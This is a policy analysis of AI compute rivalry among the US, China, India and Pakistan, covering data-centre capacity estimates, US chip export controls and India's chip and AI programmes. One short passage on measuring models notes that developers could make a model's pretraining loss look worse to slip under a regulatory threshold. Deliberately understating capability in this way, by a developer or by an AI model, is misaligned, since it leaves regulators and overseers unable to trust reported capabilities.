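| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | about 2 to 1 |
| Share of known AI supercomputer performance, early 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, November 2026 | about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 14 to 1 |
| Total computing power of new chips | Nvidia | Huawei | about 25 to 1 |

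The measures differ partly because many data centres do not run AI, and partly because Chinese chips are slower and less efficient. Nvidia also sells its chips around the world, so its lead over Huawei is not the same as America's lead over China. The power figures are also uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15, a much wider range than estimates of its warhead numbers.

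Estimating a single site's capacity resembles estimating a nuclear arsenal. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units at Horinger in satellite images and worked out how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for modern AI chips. Water vapour above a cooling tower and fans blurred by motion suggested that other buildings were in use. They then worked out which chips were probably inside from Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months for installation.

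Their estimates for Horinger range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, so the comparison holds up well despite the uncertainty. But a satellite image of a data centre does not show who uses the chips or for what, just as an image of a silo may not show whether it contains a missile. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information about the customers.

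Compute is also an increasingly poor guide to what AI can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than additional compute. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. California and New York use that number as a threshold for deciding which models their AI safety laws cover, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that Anthropic now recommends a threshold one-tenth as high.

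Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as the final training run. A rival that watched only data centres would see much of the investment but could miss a discovery that made the same chips far more useful.

One way to measure the models themselves is by pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This is a model's error in predicting text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. It leaves out the skills models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as solving scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index (149 against 137). A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing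 o3, the more capable model.

Developers could also make their loss look worse with little harm to their business, since customers do not pay for a low loss. It is harder to make a model perform badly on a broad index without lying or selling a worse product.

Individual tests of AI ability become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025. They could hardly go higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids this problem by combining many tests into one score. On that index, the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

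Public tests cannot measure a model that its developer keeps private. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on its version of the index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. Outsiders know these scores only because Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee it and how they divide their compute. Foreign governments would still need a way to verify these reports.

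### Which spending could pass a reaction along

Military AI and China's domestic chip programmes seem most likely to set off reactions that spread from one country to the next. If the United States used AI to find mobile missiles, China would have reason to respond with better concealment, more missiles or similar systems of its own, and India might then worry about those systems. China's chip programmes are already partly a response to American export controls. The chips could alarm India if the Chinese armed forces used them, but much less if only factories did.

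Spending on chatbots, advertising and office software is unlikely to be aimed at rival states as warheads are, even when it is enormous. A Chinese company may copy an American product to keep its customers, but that gives neither government a military reason to spend more. If the Chinese company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it also gives Indian and American developers something useful, whereas a state that builds a warhead doesn't give its rivals one.

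Large private data centres fall between investment that is aimed at rivals and investment that is not, because governments may fear their potential uses more than their current ones. That fear would be much easier to justify if the US or Chinese government reserved a large share of private compute for military or intelligence work.

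## How US chip export controls on China reach India and other states

The United States aims its chip export controls at China, but they also affect which chips companies in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates can buy. The controls affect India directly, whether or not China builds anything, as American limits on nuclear trade did before the 2008 waiver.

### Thresholds, licences and foreign-made chips

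The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, lists the thresholds. The strictest controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that pack enough performance into each square millimetre. The density test prevents manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling more, smaller chips. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

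BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban.

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so controls on American factories alone would not cover them. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools, and nearly every advanced factory uses some. Since October 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has also needed a licence for these chips anywhere in the world.

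| Date | Change | Effect outside China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Foreign factories that use American technology lose Chinese customers |
| October 2023 | New thresholds; more countries need licences | Covers the Emirates, Pakistan and Chinese-owned companies everywhere |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Mainly affects suppliers to China |
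| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule; separate checks on chip factories' customers | Caps for most countries, including India |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | The caps never take effect |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China | None for most countries |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences | Affects their data centres in Southeast Asia |
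| November 2026 | Licences for renting computing power to Chinese companies | Five more countries need licences |

The controls have not become steadily tighter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS promised a replacement when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. BIS then took 18 months to formally repeal the rule, and during that time companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used this uncertainty to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licences. Trump administration officials disagree about whether this loophole ever existed.

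In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some chip sales to China easier. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. An exporter can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. If Nvidia shipped 100,000 H200s in the United States, it could ship 50,000 to China, which is as many H100-class chips as India's basic cap would have allowed over three years. BIS still presumes refusal for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting an H200 in China than in Malaysia.

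### How a ban on one buyer spreads to others

Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 in Malaysia but $45,000 in China because Chinese companies cannot buy it legally. A trader who moves 1,000 chips from Malaysia to China earns $15 million before costs. If the United States blocks that trader, the price gap remains and another trader can profit from it. The obvious next step is to require licences in the countries where traders buy the chips.

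Chinese companies have other ways around a ban. They can buy chips through a subsidiary abroad, which the 2023 controls tried to stop. They can also rent chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, so the chips never enter China. Each time the United States closes a route, it has to regulate more people who have no intention of helping China.

The current rule on rented chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined total processing performance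 (TPP) of 12 million, which is only about 760 H100s. Operators must add up the chips in data centres that work together as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, since BIS does not consider them a comparable threat.

BIS also now requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion to buyers the United States meant to exclude. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS can add more countries, and it threatens any country that tolerates evasion with import restrictions or a lower status under its export rules.

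### What India's cap would have meant

The AI Diffusion Rule went much further. It divided the world into 18 favoured partners, countries under arms embargoes, and everyone else. India and Pakistan were both in the last group. Each country in that group could install chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at a TPP of 15,800 each. The cap was the same for every country in the group, and *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out that India would have been allowed no more chips than the Solomon Islands.

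Indian buyers had other routes to the chips, which Sahu and Rao (2025) describe for Indian readers in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary licences for India, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, after a security agreement with Washington | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Each approved company in India, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
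| Each approved company in India, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
| Small purchases, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Each approved American cloud company | 7% of its worldwide computing power | 70,000 if it owned a million |

Approved companies' chips did not count towards the national cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms. One approved Indian company could therefore have installed twice as many chips in 2025 as all unapproved buyers in India combined could have installed in three years.

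But approval would have been difficult to get. A company had to meet US government cybersecurity standards and remove China from its supply chain. Sahu and Rao thought approval was implausible without assurances between the US and Indian governments, so the generous limits in the table partly depended on India's relations with Washington.

The basic cap would have covered the chips secured by the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, but perhaps not all of India's imports. In January 2025 the mission planned to install 10,000 to 18,000 chips, at most 36% of the cap if all were H100s. By February 2026 it had secured about 38,000, or 76%, according to Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026). In the same article Sunil Gupta, who runs the Indian cloud company Yotta, says India imports 20,000 to 25,000 high-end chips a year. At that rate, imports over three years would total 60,000 to 75,000,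 more than the basic cap but less than the doubled one.

Because the cap limited computing power, newer chips would have used it up sooner. Sahu and Rao equate 50,000 H100s with about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, roughly one year of India's imports. An American chip executive quoted by the Carnegie Endowment put the limit for next-generation chips at about 17,000, slightly below the upper end of the Indian government's own plan. The cap would therefore probably have started to matter in 2026, first for Indian companies that had failed to get approval.

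The risk of diversion to China only partly explains these limits. BIS wrote that it had set the company limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. Capped countries would have stayed behind even if none of their chips reached China. The national caps were also a poor limit on total diversion, because they would have allowed the more than 100 countries in the group a combined total of over five million H100s.

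### India's response

India mostly responded by bargaining for better treatment. In February 2025, a month after BIS issued the rule, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump launched a technology partnership called TRUST. Indian analysts argued that the caps would undermine the partnership's plans for American-built AI infrastructure in India. The repeal removed the caps, but India made no known concession in return, and companies and other governments had also objected to the rule.

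In a preliminary trade agreement in February 2026, the United States and India promised to increase trade in "GPUs and other goods used in data centres". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the main type of AI chip.) According to Business Today, India already faced no American limits on AI chips, so the agreement changed nothing immediately. Manish Rawat, an analyst at TechInsights, said the agreement signalled stable policy but was not legally binding.

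India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, in February 2026. Indian officials remained worried that the United States could cut off access to AI. In June, after restrictions involving Anthropic, the Indian government said the United States had promised continued access (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

On 15 November India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said it covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing (Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). The signatories plan working groups, but the declaration does not name China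 or give anyone automatic access to controlled technology (MakhanaMornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026)).

Singapore also signed the declaration, and on the same day BIS released the rule that requires licences for Singapore. Signing therefore offers little protection by itself, and India's better treatment must have other causes.

Some Indians want their country to depend less on the United States. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) urges India to ask what the world needs from it, not only what it can build on other countries' infrastructure. Sahu and Rao recommend exploring chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard that no government controls. Both are long-term plans. For now, India buys American chips, and its government is also funding a domestic chip industry.

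### Who gains and who loses

| State | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Cap of 50,000 H100s | No licence for ordinary purchases |
| United Arab Emirates | The same cap | Licence needed |
| Malaysia | The same cap | Licence needed, except for American-owned companies |
| Pakistan | The same cap | Licence needed |

Pakistan and the Emirates need licences because they belong to a group of countries the United States watches for missile technology. BIS removed India from that group in 2011, as relations improved after the nuclear agreement. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given Pakistan the same basic cap as India, so repealing it widened the difference between them. The missiles Pakistan builds against India now make it harder for Pakistan to buy AI chips, even for civilian use.

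A licence requirement is less of an obstacle for a state that can offer the United States something in return. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42, the leading Emirati AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips or their equivalent. The Emirates had money to invest, and G42 had already agreed to reduce its ties to China. Pakistan has much less money to offer and depends heavily on China for arms.

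Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face US controls because networks there passed chips on to China, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). Malaysia began requiring its own permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, but the United States still listed it among the countries facing controls. The controls exempt American-owned companies, which gives them an advantage over Malaysian competitors.

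The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) suggests that the new limits on Southeast Asia could help India become a global data-centre hub. The Indian conglomerates Reliance, Adani and Tata are already working on major projects. However, Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that India is building computing capacity faster than it can use it. A shortage of chips is not India's main problem at the moment, so India may gain more from hosting foreign companies than from developing AI.

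India's advantage would shrink if Chinese companies moved their rented computing there, because Indian data centres would then need licences too and BIS could add India to its list. If BIS found large-scale diversion through India and still left it off the list, that would show that Washington gives more weight to rivalry with China than to diversion when deciding which countries to list.

### China's countermeasures

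China has responded partly by replacing American chips with its own. In 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing wanted companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers even where the United States allowed sales of American chips. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to speed up this effort, according to Business Today's *US China chip war escalates* (2026). But Huawei's output is still far smaller than Nvidia's.

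China also controls materials that other countries need. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced large tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. That October it claimed authority over some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign-made chips. It suspended the October rules a month later as part of a trade truce.

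Beijing says these controls protect national security and stop the spread of materials with military uses. The materials do have such uses, but the timing of the controls suggests that China also wanted to retaliate and gain bargaining power. China suspended the October rules once the United States made concessions, which it would have had little reason to do if security were its only concern. The November 2026 chip rule may start another round of retaliation. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response when they announced the rule.

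China's rare-earth licences affected India, as American chip rules had. Indian carmakers ran short of magnets in mid-2025, although the dispute was between China and the United States. China has also reportedly held back factory equipment and skilled workers from India. In 2025 Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, recalled more than 300 Chinese engineers from its Indian factories.

China did not announce a policy on equipment or engineers, so it gave no official reason. The simplest explanation is that Chinese officials wanted to keep the jobs that would leave as Apple moved production to India. They may also have wanted to respond to India's restrictions on Chinese investment and visas after the 2020 border clash. Neither explanation has much to do with AI, and assembling iPhones is very different from making advanced chips. Similar limits on equipment for India's chip factories would be better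 evidence that China wants to hold India back in AI.

### Stopping diversion or pushing states towards China

There is good evidence that chips reach China through other countries. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is roughly a million chips, more than 25 times the number the IndiaAI Mission had secured. Chinese companies have also ordered chips from foreign factories. In 2024 researchers found components made by the Taiwanese company TSMC in Huawei's AI processors, although the United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

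The controls also affect the rental of computing capacity, which a rule on physical shipments alone would not cover. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Companies that sell Nvidia's chips have begun warning smaller cloud providers not to rent to Chinese customers (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026)).

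Better enforcement might achieve some of the same results without new controls on whole countries. House Democrats are asking whether American officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, which involves Nvidia chips in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If they did, a licence requirement for every buyer in Singapore partly makes up for those officials' mistakes.

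The evidence that controls push states towards China is weaker. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced an AI project using Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Earlier that month, BIS had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Huawei also has few chips to export while Chinese demand exceeds supply. Sahu and Rao expected the AI Diffusion Rule to tie India more closely to American suppliers, since approved companies would find it costly to switch to Huawei.

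India is especially unlikely to buy AI chips from Huawei because of its border dispute with China, but Pakistan is much more likely to. If Huawei begins exporting these chips in large numbers, the United States will have less power to limit what third countries buy, and Pakistan could be among the first buyers.

The November rule fits the evidence of diversion better than the 2025 caps did. It focuses on Chinese customers and countries with known resale networks, whereas the caps would have limited India without comparable evidence against it.

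## Whether India's AI and chip programmes respond to China, and Pakistan's to India

If India's government funds domestic chip factories and AI models because of China, the link from China to India exists in AI as well as in nuclear weapons, and Pakistan might react to India's programmes in turn.

### What India has built

The Indian cabinet approved the India Semiconductor Mission in December 2021 with a budget of 760 billion rupees, just over $10 billion. The government offered to pay up to half the cost of new chip and display factories, according to the announcement on the prime minister's website, PMIndia. By July 2026 it had approved 12 plants, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*. Nine of them are packaging plants, which encase finished chips and add the connections that link them to other electronics. Three packaging plants have begun commercial production. The first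 factory to make silicon chips should open in 2028.

None of these plants will make advanced AI chips. India has started with 28- to 110-nanometre technology, which suits cars, appliances and telecoms equipment, while Nvidia's H100 AI chip uses a process of about 4 nanometres. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a second phase, which includes research on more advanced chips, worth 1.275 trillion rupees (roughly $14 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar).

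India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. The government promised at least 10,000 GPUs, along with Indian models, datasets and money for start-ups, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The mission has since secured about 38,000 GPUs and chosen 20 model proposals to support. Sarvam, a Bangalore start-up, has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). BharatGen, a government-funded project, has a 17-billion-parameter model that covers 22 Indian languages, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026).

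Private companies own the 38,000 GPUs, and the government subsidises the start-ups and researchers who rent them. The electronics and IT ministry's answer to Parliament, *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025), reported that companies had offered 18,693 GPUs in the first round and had already installed 14,461 of them. The mission therefore made many existing chips cheaper to use, though companies may have bought some of them because they expected the subsidy.

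Few people are using the GPUs. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," said an official quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs running together would use up those hours in about ten days, although the 9.3 million may leave out some of the time given to model developers. The government now plans to add 10,000 GPUs, buy five years of their time in advance and encourage the owners to sell spare capacity abroad.

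Foreign companies are separately investing in data centres in India. Google promised $15 billion for a site in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India that December. Each sum is more than ten times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. These companies can serve customers anywhere from India, so their investments are weak evidence of what the Indian government fears.

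### Four explanations

| Explanation | Timing | Official reasons | Design | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of China | Soon after Chinese advances or border crises | Security, perhaps naming China | No Chinese technology | Grows with China's spending or with tension |
| Dependence on the United States | Soon after American restrictions | Control over essential technology | Alternatives to American chips and models | Enough to replace the most important imports |
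| Jobs and industrial policy | After shortages, or when investors are looking for sites | Employment, exports and investment | Subsidies open to foreign companies; ordinary chips | Depends on how many factories apply |
| Prestige | After another country's success | World rankings and leadership | Models that India can call its own | Enough for a visible result |

Officials often call the programmes a matter of "sovereignty", but this gives little basis for choosing between the first two rows, because India could want independence from China, the United States or both.

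### The border clash and what followed

India's quickest technological reaction to China was to block 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, two weeks after the deadly border clash of June 2020. It blocked many more over the following months. Its limits on Chinese investment are less clearly a reaction to the clash, because India began requiring government approval for investment from neighbouring countries two months earlier, in April 2020, and said it wanted to prevent cheap takeovers during the pandemic.

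India's chip programme came 18 months after the clash, but it also came during a worldwide chip shortage, as The Tribune's *Amid supply crunch, Rs76K crore push for making semiconductors* reported. The shortage explains the timing at least as well as the clash does. India had also been trying to attract chip factories since 2007.

The 2021 announcement may allude to China where it describes "trusted sources" of chips as important to the security of critical information infrastructure "in the current geopolitical scenario". China is a large supplier of older types of chip, the kind India plans to make, so worry about Chinese supplies could well have been part of the motive. But the announcement gives far more space to investment, electronics manufacturing and economic growth, and neither it nor the IndiaAI announcement names a rival. That omission is only weak evidence that the programmes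 were not a response to China, since governments can have diplomatic reasons not to name a rival in an economic plan.

The budget is a better test of whether fear of China drives India's chip programme. Relations improved in 2025, when India resumed tourist visas for Chinese citizens and direct flights restarted, which should have reduced any pressure from that fear to expand the programme. But the government announced a second phase in its February 2026 budget, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026), and the cabinet then approved 68% more money for it than for the first. Security planners might discount the improvement because the border remains unsettled, but that would not explain why spending rose.

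### The reaction to DeepSeek

The best evidence of an Indian reaction to Chinese AI comes from January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the 20th. Ten days later Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, called for proposals to build Indian models and promised one within months. Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the official release, compared India's 18,693 GPUs with the 2,000 used to train DeepSeek and the 25,000 used for ChatGPT. (The comparison flatters India, because a whole country would share its GPUs.)

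DeepSeek probably influenced the announcement more than the programme. The cabinet had approved money for Indian models ten months earlier. The ministry had invited companies to offer GPUs in August 2024 and opened their price bids on 22 January 2025, so it would have had something to announce around then without DeepSeek.

Vaishnaw also offered to host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers after security checks, so he does not seem to have treated it mainly as a threat. According to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, several Indian AI leaders said DeepSeek had inspired them by building a leading model for much less money than its competitors. DeepSeek's success made India's own project look more affordable, an effect that a new Chinese missile would not have on India's missile programme. India may therefore react to Chinese AI without feeling less secure.

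The government-backed GPU total then rose from 18,693 to more than 34,000 by the end of May, as Digital India's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) reported. The dates alone don't show whether DeepSeek also prompted this increase. The United States issued its rule capping India's chip imports in the same month that R1 appeared, so India may have been securing chips before the cap took effect. Companies that failed to qualify in the first round also had GPUs ready to offer. The mission's total budget did not change after R1, which suggests that the government saw no emergency.

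### American restrictions and Chinese models

India got a sharper warning about the United States in June 2026. According to Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026), the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, and Indian developers and analysts responded by calling for independent AI infrastructure. The warning probably did not prompt the second chip programme, which went to the cabinet the following month. The programme had been in the budget since February, and the finance ministry's committee had cleared nearly the same sum by 30 June.

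The design of the AI mission only partly fits the dependence explanation. Indian models could replace some American ones, especially for Indian languages. But the hardware makes India more dependent, because the GPUs and other AI chips come from American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel. A government that mainly feared an American cut-off would probably put more money into chips it could get elsewhere, even if they were worse.

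Sarvam's business shows how little the mission does to keep Chinese technology out. In November 2026 its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The same week, Sarvam launched a service selling access to open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, alongside its own. Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day with one DeepSeek model, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026).

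Many Indians objected online. Sarvam replied that private investors had paid for the chips behind the service, that it needed the revenue and that customers' data would stay in India. The government defended the company, saying that its support was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Free Press Journal reported in *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* that the state may take a 1–2% stake in the company in return for subsidised compute.

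This decision is consistent with the TikTok ban if India cares more about who controls the data than about where the software comes from. A Chinese company runs TikTok and handles its users' data, whereas Sarvam runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers. An Indian ban on Chinese open-weight models, even those hosted by Indian companies, would be strong evidence that fear of China now shapes AI policy, but the government has done nearly the opposite.

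### Jobs and prestige

Jobs and industrial policy explain the chip programme best. Most of the approved plants do packaging, which needs less advanced technology than making chips. The government also changed the subsidy to a flat 50% of project costs for every generation of chip technology, which helps to attract factories of any kind (PMIndia's *Cabinet approves modifications in Programme for Development of Semiconductors*). A government trying to catch up with China in advanced chips would have kept the largest subsidies for the most advanced plants. The programme also has strategic aims, which include reducing imports and making enough chips to meet 75% of India's demand by 2030 (IANS's *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026)). That target looks out of reach because no silicon factory is due before 2028.

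Prestige matters more for the AI mission. Narendra Modi described its approval as a leap towards making India "a global leader in AI innovation", and ministers like to cite the country's place in Stanford University's AI rankings. Officials' attention to the number of GPUs is also consistent with a concern for prestige, since a large total looks impressive even when demand is low. In *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) cites an estimate that compute subsidies take over 40% of the mission's budget. He would rather the mission paid for data in Indian languages, because computing gets cheaper even without Indian subsidies.

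Prestige alone would not explain India's AI programme. A government that wanted only a showpiece could have given most of the GPUs to one company, but India has supported hundreds of projects, including work on farming and weather forecasts. If India cut the subsidy for ordinary users but kept supporting the flagship models, prestige would look like the main motive.

### Is the programme large enough to counter China?

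The table compares the Indian budgets with Chinese and American spending. The sums cover different periods and mix public with private money, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, over five years | $1.2 billion |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre alone | $6.4 billion |
| Planned investment in Chinese computing capacity, over five years | $532 billion |
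| India's second chip programme | about $14 billion |
| China's third state chip fund, 2024 | about $47 billion |
| US CHIPS Act, 2022 | about $53 billion |

The IndiaAI Mission is too small to count as an attempt to match China. Even if all of its spending were a response to China, it would amount to about 0.2% of what China plans to invest in computing. If all 38,000 of its GPUs were H100s, they would have less than half the capacity of Horinger and about 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

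India does not match China's number of warheads either, because it aims for assured retaliation, which does not require equal numbers. Its AI policy could have a similar aim, such as keeping enough engineers, chips and models to manage if foreign suppliers cut it off. The cost would depend on India's needs and hardly at all on how much China spends. India's AI budget is too small to match China's, but concern about China could still be a reason for the policy. The chip programme is closer in scale to its foreign counterparts, and it could reduce India's dependence on Chinese components without limiting Chinese AI.

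India would clearly be reacting to China if it raised its AI budget soon after a Chinese advance, gave that advance as the reason and reserved the extra compute for uses that mattered against China. The closest match so far is India's January 2025 call for proposals, which met only the timing condition.

### Pakistan's AI policy

ICMA's *Pakistan’s National AI Policy 2025* (2025) traces Pakistan's first national AI policy to a presidential training initiative in 2018 and a draft in May 2023, ten months before India approved the IndiaAI Mission. Pakistan approved the final policy in July 2025, 16 months after India approved the mission and two months after the conflict between the two countries. This timing could suggest a reaction to either event, but the Digital Rights Foundation's *DRF Analyses Pakistans National AI Policy 2025* (2026) found the foundation's comments on the 2023 draft still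 relevant to the final version, so neither event seems to have changed the policy completely.

The final text of Pakistan's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Ministry of IT and Telecom, 2025) does not mention India, China or the United States. Its stated reasons are growth, better public services, a young workforce and less dependence on imported technology. Its priority areas include schools, hospitals, farming and energy. Aneel Salman, who chaired the committee behind the policy, wrote in *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all* that the armed forces took part in the consultations. But the council that will oversee the policy reserves no seat for them or the defence ministry.

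Pakistan's silence about India is more informative than India's silence about China, because Pakistani officials readily name India when they announce weapons, as they did with the new rocket force in 2025. A civilian ministry has less reason to name India, particularly if it wants foreign investors, but citing the rivalry would also have been an easy way to argue for a bigger budget.

Pakistan's compute plans are vague. Its AI policy calls for a "national AI compute grid" of high-performance computing centres but sets no number of chips and no total capacity. The country's AI fund is to receive at least 30% of an existing research fund. Some of the policy's targets conflict, with one passage promising computing resources to 100 academic institutions and another to 150. Pakistan is presumably not trying to keep up with India's GPU total, or it would have set a total of its own.

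Pakistan's one very large promise came in May 2025, when its finance ministry set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for Bitcoin mining and AI data centres. Pakistan & Gulf Economist lists the allocation among the steps leading to the country's AI policy. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, it could power 1.4 million of these chips, nearly 40 times as many as the IndiaAI Mission has secured. The comparison mainly shows that Pakistan has spare electricity but no comparable supply of chips. A wish to sell surplus power explains the allocation more simply than a response to India does, although it was announced two weeks after the fighting between the two countries stopped.

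Pakistan will need either American licences or Chinese suppliers to obtain chips. The policy seeks partnerships with "global AI leaders" without choosing between the United States and China, and it notes that Pakistan had no documented commercial partnerships in AI at the time. China is a model as well as a possible supplier. The Regional Knowledge Sharing Initiative's *Building a Competitive Digital Economy in Pakistan* (2025) summarises a talk in which an IT ministry official recommended learning from China. Huawei and Google have both offered digital training in Pakistan, but this training does not provide the hardware for a compute grid.

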